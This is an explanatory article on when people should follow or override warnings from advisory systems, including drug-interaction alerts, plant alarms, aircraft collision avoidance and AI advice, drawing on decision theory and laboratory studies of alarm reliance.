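# When humans should defer to AI advisories and when they should override them

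## Advisories, overrides and the terms used to study them

An *advisory* is a warning or recommendation that a person can follow or reject. An advisory system produces it from data about a patient, a machine or a vehicle. The simplest advisory is an alarm or alert, which is a sound, light or message that signals a condition needing attention. Factories, aircraft and hospitals have used advisory systems for decades, and newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose diagnoses and plans of action. Both the systems and the people who use them are sometimes wrong, so it matters when a person follows an advisory and when they reject it.

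### Three advisories

A doctor orders sumatriptan, a migraine drug, for a patient who already takes the antidepressant fluoxetine. An alert appears on the screen because the two drugs together can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous overstimulation of the nervous system. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied alerts like this in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The software checks each new order against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug interaction rules. The message names the interaction and often suggests a course of action, such as not using the two drugs together. The alert has no time limit, and the order waits until the doctor cancels it or overrides the alert. A doctor who isn't too busy can therefore open the chart or call a pharmacist before deciding.

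A high-pressure alarm in a refinery starts with a sensor that measures the pressure in a vessel. When the reading passes a fixed value, the setpoint, a tone sounds in the control room and the operator's screen shows which vessel is affected. The International Society of Automation's report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (ISA, 2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Routine events do not qualify. Slides on alarm management for chemical engineers (IChemE, 2021) list "pump stopped" as a message that should not be an alarm.

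A pressure alarm usually signals the condition and leaves the remedy to the operator. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* divides the operator's work into detection, diagnosis, planning and action, all of which must be finished before the pressure does harm. The time available varies from plant to plant, depending on how fast the pressure climbs and how far the alarm setpoint is below the danger level. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) judged manual shutdown workable if the operator can take several minutes to work out what is happening, but called for a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds.

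Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, ACAS, whose most common version is TCAS II. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to track their distance, altitude and bearing. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its booklet on TCAS II. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. If the projected gap is too small, a voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, climb" and the instruments show the vertical speed to fly. This call is a *resolution advisory*. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, it comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach in typical encounters, and the pilot should begin the climb within 5 seconds.

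### The four outcomes

*Deferring* means following an advisory when one's own judgment disagrees with it or one has not formed a judgment. A pilot who sees an empty sky but follows an advisory to climb is deferring. *Overriding* means acting against an advisory after receiving it, as when a doctor prescribes sumatriptan despite an alert. In either case, the advice may be right or wrong.

| | The person defers | The person overrides |
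|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Right advice followed: the pilot climbs and misses the other aircraft. | *Mistaken override*: the doctor dismisses a true warning and the patient falls ill. |
| **The advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: the operator shuts down a healthy unit because a sensor has failed. | *Corrective override*: the operator checks a second gauge, finds the pressure normal and keeps the unit running. |

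An override rate covers the whole right-hand column and an acceptance rate the whole left-hand column, so each mixes successes with failures. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each overrides 20, so both have an override rate of 20%. The first doctor overrides the 20 wrong alerts and makes no errors. The second overrides 20 of the right alerts and follows all 20 wrong ones, which makes 40 errors.

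Override rates are meaningful only when someone checks the cases. Prescribers in the Boston practices overrode 60 percent of the alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of overrides from the prescribers who overrode most often and judged about two-thirds of them appropriate. Raees and Papangelis (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with an AI system or switched to its answer, because such figures do not separate good acceptance from bad.

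Sorting cases into the four cells is difficult. The EUROCONTROL guide defines a resolution advisory above roughly 10,000 feet as a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same moment. Establishing that takes recorded data and later analysis, so the pilot has to choose without knowing which row of the table applies. A choice can also be sensible on the evidence available and still turn out to be mistaken, so a count of mistaken overrides may include some that were reasonable when they were made.

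### Warnings and silences

People respond to a warning system's silence as well as to its warnings. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished *compliance*, which is taking the action a warning calls for, from *reliance*, which is taking no precaution when the system is silent or reports that all is well. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburetor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the warning comes on and relies by doing nothing about ice while the warning stays off, and can sensibly do one without the other.

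Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions contain a dangerous combination. The *base rate*, or how often the condition the system looks for is present, is then 1 percent. The software warns about 50 of the 1,000, and 9 of those 50 are dangerous, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of warnings that are true, is 18 percent. It stays silent on the other 950, of which 949 are safe, so its *negative predictive value*, the share of silences or all-clears that are true, is 99.9 percent. The system is fairly sensitive, catching nine in ten dangerous orders, but about four in five of its warnings are false. A doctor therefore has excellent grounds to rely on its silence and much weaker grounds to comply with any single warning, though weak grounds may be enough if the harm is grave.

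Much of the newer writing on AI uses "reliance" more loosely to mean any acceptance of a system's advice. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect AI advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance", the two bad outcomes in the table.

### Too much use and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two opposite failures in how people use automation. *Misuse* is depending on a system so heavily that people monitor it badly or let it bias their decisions, while *disuse* is neglecting a system that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

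Disuse is not always the user's fault. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much of it to false alarms, many of which occurred because designers had weighed false alarms against missed cases without considering the base rate. They used another term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects human performance.

Misuse and disuse are patterns of behavior, and each has a psychological counterpart. *Alarm fatigue* is a weaker or slower response to warnings after exposure to many that needed no action. A nurse who has silenced forty harmless monitor alarms in a shift may walk more slowly to the next one. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes the same effect in prescribing, where too many alerts desensitize physicians until they override useful ones along with the rest. *Automation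 bias* is following wrong automated advice, or missing what the system missed, despite contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might overlook a visible tumor because the software did not mark it.

The usual proposed remedy is *trust calibration*, which means matching how far a person trusts a system to how reliable it is in the case at hand. A driver who trusts a navigation app on highways but doubts it on forest tracks, where its maps are poor, has well-calibrated trust. Lee and See distinguish calibration from *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in the system's capability. Someone who puts 80 percent trust in a system that is right 80 percent of the time has the right level of trust on average, but may still not know which fifth of the advice to reject.

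Automation prepares people badly for picking out that fifth. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to include the hardest cases. An operator who only watches a process loses the manual skill and working knowledge that running it would have maintained. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual even though the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

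Closer watching does not solve this. In the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. And if a plant installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough, the person monitoring it has no obvious basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to refuse.

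### Degrees of override authority

*Override authority* is the rule that says who may reject an advisory, under what conditions and with what record. A hospital policy that lets any prescriber dismiss an alert after typing a reason is one such rule. From the weakest constraint on the person to the strongest, the main degrees are these:

1. **Free to ignore.** The Boston software showed its least serious interaction alerts without interrupting the order, and the doctor could carry on without answering.
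2. **Must give a reason.** For interactions likely to cause serious injury, the doctor had to select a reason such as "Will monitor as recommended" before going on. A reason on record is no proof of the deed: when Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with that reason, they found the monitoring in 43.
3. **Needs a second person.** A hospital might require a pharmacist to countersign the override. A password can serve the same end if someone else holds it; Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a password system at a Japanese university hospital.
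4. **Must comply.** The UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The Boston software enforced a similar rule for life-threatening interactions: the doctor could not proceed without discontinuing the interacting drug. A pilot can physically disobey, whereas the software gave the doctor no way to.
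5. **The system acts by itself.** On many newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the resolution advisory while the pilot monitors it, although the pilot may still choose to fly it by hand.

Collision avoidance is near the strict end partly because time is short, but also because pilots can misjudge what they see. EUROCONTROL points out that a pilot who sees traffic may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The other crew may also be responding to their own advisory already. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, so a pilot who ignores the advisory also limits the other aircraft's options. The authority's training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, therefore calls for pilots to respond even when they believe there is no threat.

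Under this rule, pilots will sometimes follow wrong advice. The system doesn't account for controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions, so it can call for a maneuver when both aircraft were about to level off safely at different heights. The FAA booklet reports safety studies in which TCAS II caused some critical near-collisions but reduced the total to less than a tenth of what it would have been without the system. These studies compare having the system with not having it, so they support a duty to comply every time only if pilots cannot pick out the bad advisories in the seconds they have. The evidence about hindsight supports that assumption.

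The case for automatic action rests partly on how often people fail. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that companies typically claim a failure rate for operator action of one in ten demands, and one in a hundred at best. A plant that needs a lower failure rate than that cannot rely solely on an operator responding to an alarm.

### What AI changes

A pressure alarm indicates only whether a reading has passed a setpoint, whereas an AI system can offer a diagnosis, a course of treatment or a plan for repairing a machine. Such advice does not always fit neatly into the four outcomes. A ten-step plan may contain nine good steps, and a doctor may accept the diagnosis but change the dose. Each part of the advice may therefore need to be classified separately, both as right or wrong and as deferred to or overridden.

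Errors are also harder to foresee in systems that have learned their task from examples. Engineers can list most of the ways in which a threshold alarm fails: the sensor drifts, a wire breaks, or someone enters the wrong setpoint. Pilots learn a comparable list for collision avoidance systems. They learn from the CAA guidance, for example, that the system does not detect aircraft without transponders and can react improperly to false altitude reports. There is no such short list for a learned system. It may fail on a case that looks ordinary to an expert after succeeding on a harder one, and its explanation of a wrong answer can be as fluent as its explanation of a right one. A good record is therefore a weaker guide to the next case, particularly if that case differs from those used to measure the record.

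Checking advice also takes more work than checking an alarm. An operator can compare a pressure alarm with a second gauge, but checking a diagnosis may mean making the diagnosis again. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even where this is less efficient. Otherwise, a person who disagrees with the computer cannot trace where the disagreement begins. Large AI models generally do not meet this condition, because a doctor or an operator could not retrace their internal computations, and the reasons they print may not match those computations.

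## When following the advice has the higher expected value

Whether to follow advice depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory combines these into an *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Many people are surprised that a probably false warning can still deserve a response, and that a person who is good at spotting a system's errors can still make matters worse by overriding it.

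### How likely a warning is to be true

The positive predictive value follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It needs the base rate, the *hit rate* (the share of real hazards that set off a warning) and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless cases that set one off):

positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

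The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a true warning, and the denominator is the share that produce any warning.

When a hazard is present in only 1 case in 1,000, a system with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent will give mostly false warnings. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the system warns about 99 of them. It also warns about 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. So 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9 percent, are true. Most warnings are false because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones, even though the system is wrong about only 1 percent of each.

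Doctors often do the same calculation with odds. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) multiply the odds before a test by the test's *likelihood ratio*, which for a positive result is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 99, so odds of 1 to 999 become 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The warning is strong evidence that makes the hazard 90 times as probable, but the hazard was very improbable to begin with.

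People often neglect the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with a hit rate of 80 percent, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a base rate of 1 percent. Only about 7 percent of women who test positive once have cancer, yet some physicians estimate 80 percent, which is the hit rate.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, state that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Once a warning has sounded, the hazards that the system misses on other occasions have no bearing on whether this warning is correct.

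### When a probably false warning deserves a response

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *F* the cost of a needless response and *M* the cost of a miss. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not responding has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, responding has the higher expected value when the chance that a warning is true is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If 9 percent of warnings are true, the person should therefore respond, even though 91 percent are false. Responding to all 1,098 warnings leads to 999 needless responses, while ignoring them all leads to 99 misses, which are as bad as 1,980 needless responses.

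*F* and *M* are each the loss from the wrong action minus the loss from the right one in the same situation. A patient with the disease suffers some loss even with treatment, so *M* includes only the additional loss from not being treated.

Such harms are hard to put into numbers. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the threshold for medical use in 1980, and Nixon and colleagues blame its limited uptake on the need to specify in advance how bad every outcome would be. They suggest working backwards from the probability. A probability of *p* justifies action if a miss is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a needless response. For the drug-interaction software described earlier, whose warnings were true 18 percent of the time, the ratio is about 4.6. A doctor who can't put a number on the harm of a drug reaction may still be able to judge whether it is five times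 as bad as changing the prescription.

Nixon and colleagues give the example of a healthy woman of 40 with bacteria in her urine and no symptoms. She has about a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it would not be that much worse, and recommend waiting.

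Each response to a warning has its own threshold for how likely the hazard must be. Shutting down a refinery unit is expensive, but reading a second gauge takes a minute, so many warnings that are far too unreliable to justify a shutdown still justify checking the gauge. If missing the hazard would be a thousand times worse than losing that minute, and the gauge would reveal the hazard, the check is worth making whenever the hazard's probability is above about 0.1 percent.

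### The break-even rule for overrides

Responding to every warning is only one policy. A person could also follow most of a system's advice and reject some of it. In a decision with two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer and rejecting right advice always gives the wrong one. Suppose the advice is right a share *a* of the time. The person overrides a share *w* of the wrong advice and a share *m* of the right advice. Compared with always following, the overrides gain (1 − *a*) × *w* in accuracy and lose *a* × *m*. They raise accuracy only if

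*w* ÷ *m* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

| Share of advice that is right | Ratio the person must exceed | Most right advice a person can reject without loss, if they catch 80% of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 26.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.8% |

A person who overrides 80 percent of the wrong advice and only 5 percent of the right advice is 16 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. With a system that is right 75 percent of the time, this person raises accuracy to about 91 percent. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same skill lowers accuracy to about 94 percent, because right advice is so common that rejecting 5 percent of it adds more errors than the correct overrides remove. Overrides improve accuracy if more than half of them correct an error.

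When the two mistakes do different amounts of harm, the right-hand side is multiplied by the harm from a mistaken override divided by the harm from following wrong advice. In the running example, 9 percent of warnings are true and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless response, so the required ratio is about 2. Rejecting warnings at random has a ratio of only 1, so it increases the total harm even though nine in ten warnings are false. A quick check that leads people to reject 90 percent of the false warnings and 5 percent of the true ones reduces the total harm from that of 999 needless responses to that of about 199. The best policy here is to check every warning and override only after the check.

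When there are more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) describes an example in which an aid is right 70 percent of the time and a user working alone is right 60 percent of the time. The user accepts half of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, and has less time left to solve the problems where they reject it, so their accuracy on those falls to 40 percent. Together, the user and the aid are right 55 percent of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user instead accepts 70 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice, the pair is right 66 percent of the time, which is still worse than the aid alone.

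Judging one's own limits worked better in these calculations. If the user first judges whether they can solve a problem, is right about that 70 percent of the time, and takes the aid's answer when they think they can't, the pair reaches 74 percent accuracy. This assumes that the judgment takes no time and that the aid's errors are unrelated to the user's.

### Grounds for an override

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic case for overriding a formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would override the equation because it has no input for broken legs.

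People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overriding a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who were free to modify a formula's predictions found too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. They thought clinicians who overrode more sparingly might do better than the formula, but said nobody had tested this adequately.

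A fact is a good ground for an override if it is much more common when the advice is wrong than when it is right. A visible sensor fault can easily meet this standard. Suppose a gauge jumps to the top of its scale in half of a system's false alarms but in only 1 in 1,000 of its true ones. The jump is then 500 times as common in false alarms as in true ones, far above the ratio of 19 needed to override a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Information that the system lacks, such as a patient's remark about a medicine missing from the chart, can be an equally strong ground, provided it bears on the answer and the system doesn't already have it in another form.

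An AI's track record is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. If engineers built and tested a diagnostic model on adults, its record is little evidence of how well it will diagnose a two-year-old. Its advice about the child may still be right, but without that reason to trust it, the doctor has to order another test or rely on their own judgment, which may also be poor.

A person may also have a goal that the system does not account for. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes the patient's preferences in the treatment threshold. Suppose a drug prevents 80 percent of recurrent blood clots but causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients. If a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the paper's formula favors treatment when the risk of a clot is above 2.5 percent (2 divided by 0.8). For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot,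 the threshold is 5 percent. A patient with a 4 percent risk could therefore accept the system's predictions and still reject its advice to take the drug.

### Disagreement and the value of a second look

A feeling that the advice is wrong is much weaker evidence than a decisive fact the system lacks, such as a broken leg that will keep someone from an outing the system predicted. Suppose that a system is right in 95 of 100 two-option cases and a person is right in 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 23 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of them and the person in 4. Unless something more specific supports the person's view, whichever of the two is more accurate on that kind of case is more likely to be right when they disagree.

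Shared errors make the person even less likely to be right when they disagree with the system. A doctor and a model may both miss a faint fracture because the image is poor, or because the model learned from labels made by doctors with the same training. If the accuracy rates stay the same but the person is also wrong in 4 of the system's 5 errors, the two disagree 17 times, and the person is right only once. Agreement is also less reassuring. About 1.3 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong when errors are independent, compared with 4.8 percent when errors are shared, which is barely below the system's own error rate of 5 percent.

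Lehner and colleagues examined an extreme case where their aid solves every problem the user can solve, so whenever the user rejects wrong advice, the user's own answer is also wrong. Even if the user tells good advice from bad fairly well, the pair is right 67 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the aid alone. They concluded that designing an aid to imitate human experts may be a mistake.

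Combining a person's judgment with an alarm can bring only a modest gain, even when the two don't share errors. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the most that they can achieve together. It measures the *sensitivity* of each, which is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from dangerous cases and from harmless ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a sensitivity of 1 gives about 69 percent correct decisions. A person and an alarm that each have a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, or 74 percent correct. If the alarm has a sensitivity of 2, the same person can raise the combined sensitivity only to 2.06, which adds less than one percentage point of accuracy.

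To reach these ceilings, the person must give the alarm exactly the right weight, requiring less evidence of their own before acting when it sounds and more when it is silent. If they give too little weight to an alarm much better than they are, they do worse than the alarm alone. If they give too much weight to a poor alarm, they do worse than they would without it.

A second look helps a decision only if it could change the action. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) paired an X-ray classifier with five radiologists who had read 500 chest images for five conditions. When false positives and false negatives were counted as equally bad, the readings that improved the predicted probability also tended to improve the decision. When a false positive was counted as five times as bad as a false negative, the threshold for acting rose to 83 percent, and few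 of the classifier's estimates came near it. Under that weighting, the same readings never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

This is useful when experts have little time. When both kinds of error were weighted equally and radiologists could review only 20 percent of the images, choosing the images where a reading was most likely to improve the decision raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with 8 for choosing at random. A much simpler method, choosing the images closest to the action threshold, raised it by 14. However, Shah and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority of the other four, so an error that radiologists shared counted as a correct answer. The gains may therefore be smaller when measured against the true diagnosis.

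### When accepting worse advice pays

So far the costs have been those of the decision itself. The person deciding also bears a cost of effort, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how this can make it rational to accept advice that is worse than one's own judgment. In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or works the problem out alone. The symbols are:

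- P(AI right): the probability that the AI's answer is correct
- P(human right): the probability that the person would be correct working alone
- γ (gamma): the person's reward for a correct final answer
- β (beta): the person's penalty for a wrong one
- λ (lambda): the cost to the person, in time or mental effort, of working it out

Accepting has an expected value of P(AI right) × γ − (1 − P(AI right)) × β. Working alone has the same form, with P(human right) in place of P(AI right) and λ subtracted at the end. Accepting is at least as good for the person when

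P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a doctor would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Working the case out takes 4 minutes, and the doctor's personal stake in a correct answer, γ + β, is worth 20 minutes of effort. The last term is then 4/20, or 0.2, so the doctor does best to accept any advice that is right at least 70 percent of the time. The extra accuracy from working the case out is worth only 2 minutes to the doctor. If a wrong diagnosis takes up 500 minutes of hospital staff time, the same extra accuracy is worth 50 minutes to the hospital, so accepting the AI's advice is rational for the doctor but leaves the hospital worse off.

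This doctor already knows both accuracy rates, so more training or better explanations would not help, but higher personal stakes or an easier way of checking would. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus of λ ÷ P(human right) for each correct answer reached independently, which cancels the effort term. In their test with 180 people, a bonus on every case slightly lowered accuracy, while one limited to cases where the AI was unsure slightly raised it. Such a bonus is hard to set because an employer can rarely observe a person's effort or their accuracy on a given case.

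Accepting advice without checking it is sometimes better for the organization. If the hospital, too, would lose only 20 minutes to an error, the doctor's 4 minutes would be better spent on another patient than on checking.

### Letting the system hand over cases

An alternative is to have software decide which cases a person sees. Researchers call this *learning to defer*, but here the system defers to the human. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. Later versions also model what the expert would do with the case.

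If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to hand a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. If the system has a 70 percent chance of being right about an X-ray and the radiologist gets 85 percent of such images right, the system should hand it over. If the system has a 60 percent chance and the radiologist gets only half of such images right, it should keep the case. A rule of handing over every case that is difficult for the system would send this second image to the radiologist, who is more likely to get it wrong.

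In a common method, engineers train a model on cases for which they have both the true answer and the expert's answer. The model scores each possible answer, as well as the option of handing the case to the expert. Training raises the score of the true answer and, whenever the expert was right, the score for handing over. After training, the model outputs the highest-scoring option.

Most systems that decide when to hand a case to a human expert assume that the expert's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed standard methods, but the tests used simulated experts.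 The system also learns about the expert only from the cases it hands over, and only after someone has verified the answers.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, object that dividing cases between an expert and a model lets only one of them decide each case, so the expert can contribute only a prediction. In their alternative, *learning to ask*, a second model uses the expert's input along with the original data, and the system learns when that input is worth requesting. A doctor can then contribute an observation that improves the model's prediction, rather than having to make the prediction alone.

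### Setting the threshold for person and machine together

Designers usually set a simple alarm's threshold to best balance the alarm's own misses and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and its operator together. In their model, both monitor noisy, partly overlapping information, and the operator can confirm or reject the alarm's detections. Their combined performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors, so the threshold should take the operator's workload into account.

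Suppose a plant has 10 dangerous conditions in a month, and its operators have time to investigate 50 warnings. A sensitive alarm setting catches all 10 conditions and adds 490 false alarms, while a stricter setting catches 8 and adds 42. With the sensitive setting, operators who can't tell in advance which warnings matter will find one dangerous condition on average, because they can investigate only 50 of the 500 warnings. With the stricter setting, they can investigate every warning and find 8. A comparison that ignored the limit on operators' time would favor the sensitive setting if a miss did 300 times as much harm as a needless response, because 490 needless responses would do less harm than 2 misses plus 42 needless responses. If the operators did have time for every warning, the sensitive setting would be better, since their checks would filter out the false alarms.

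*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* draws the stronger lesson from Sorkin and Woods that a person and an alerting system together may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. False alarms are hard to keep rare when the hazard itself is rare, because a designer who also wants few misses has to accept many of them. Letting users set the alert threshold does not easily solve this problem. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) reports that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect.

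### What the calculations need

All of these rules require numbers that a workplace may not have. A hit rate from a manufacturer's tests may not hold in a different hospital, and the base rate may change with the season. Operators also often lack feedback. An operator who shuts down a unit after a warning may never learn whether the vessel would have failed, and so cannot count their own corrective and mistaken overrides.

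The threshold formula also treats the probability of a condition and the harm it does as separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. The chance of a clot is then counted twice, once as the probability of disease and again as part of the harm. Their clot threshold avoids this by treating the patient's predisposition as certain and using only the probability of the next clot.

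Meyer and Kuchar list further assumptions behind their ceilings. One is that the operator and the organization have the same payoffs, which the effort-cost model gives reason to doubt. Another is that a warning does not change the person's own evidence. A radiologist who has seen the software's mark on an image may look at the rest of it differently, in which case their reading is no longer an independent check. Laboratory experiments have also found that people do not weigh advice the way these rules prescribe.

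The hardest number to obtain is the accuracy of the advice in the case at hand. If nine-tenths of cases are routine, a system that is right 95 percent of the time might be right in 99 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of unusual ones. The break-even ratio is then 99 for a routine case and 1.5 for an unusual one. A person who applies the average figure of 19 to both will override too often in routine cases and too rarely in unusual ones.

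## Laboratory experiments with alarms and advice that are sometimes wrong

In a laboratory, researchers can set how often a system is wrong, assign people at random to a good system or a bad one, and score every choice against the known answer. They have done this with gauges, blurred images, fictitious patients and simulated drones. When a system gets better or worse, people usually adjust their trust in the right direction, but often not by enough. False alarms also do more damage than the theory predicts.

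### False alarms and misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. They used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place on the upper part of a screen. On the lower part, they watched a deliberately awkward gauge and pressed a key when its value left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. This failure occurred in half of the 80 scored trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the response was correct.

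One group worked without an aid. The other three heard a synthesized voice whenever their aid detected a failure:

- The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials.
- The aid prone to misses announced only 8 of the 40 failures but never sounded falsely.

The students knew which kind of error to expect. Silence from the aid prone to false alarms always meant that the gauge was in range, and a warning from the aid prone to misses was always correct.

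| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure the aid announced | 0.91 (unannounced) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with true warnings | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with false warnings | – | – | 35% | – |
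| Agreement with silence during a failure | – | – | – | 5% |

Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose aid missed failures kept checking the gauge, so their tracking suffered, but they responded to its warnings as fast as students with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to true warnings as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked the target badly while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. The average tracking error was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms and 182 with the aid prone to misses, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131.

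By the break-even rule, students were right to override the aid prone to false alarms. Only 56 percent of its warnings were true. Students rejected 65 percent of the false warnings and 7 percent of the true ones, so they judged about 81 percent of warnings correctly. Even with this overriding, they detected failures less well than students who had no aid.

The group with the perfect aid also lost accuracy by overriding it. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was perfectly reliable, but the students still rejected 4 percent of its warnings and reported failures in 7 percent of the trials in which it gave no warning.

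Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eye movements in a similar experiment. Thirty-nine student pilots flew simulated drones, searched the ground for targets and monitored gauges. With an aid prone to misses, they spent 19 percent of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 6 percent with a perfect aid and 13 percent with none. With an aid prone to false alarms, busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds in the other aided groups. The pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then spent about 7 more seconds checking the readings. While busy, they caught only 42 percent of failures, whereas pilots without an aid caught 92 percent. Each pilot had only ten failures to detect, so these percentages come from few events.

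Wiczorek and colleagues tested a system that made both kinds of error, whereas each of Dixon and colleagues' imperfect aids made only one. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred nine-digit grids, each shown for two seconds. In half the blocks, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared before the grid. For two groups, red cues were right 90 percent of the time and green cues were right either 75 or 95 percent of the time. For the other two groups, the figures for red and green were reversed. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue changed the amount of evidence a student needed before reporting a threat.

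Compliance depended only on how often red cues were right, as theory predicts, but reliance did not follow the theory. When red cues were right only 75 percent of the time, students ignored green cues, even though green cues were right 90 percent of the time.

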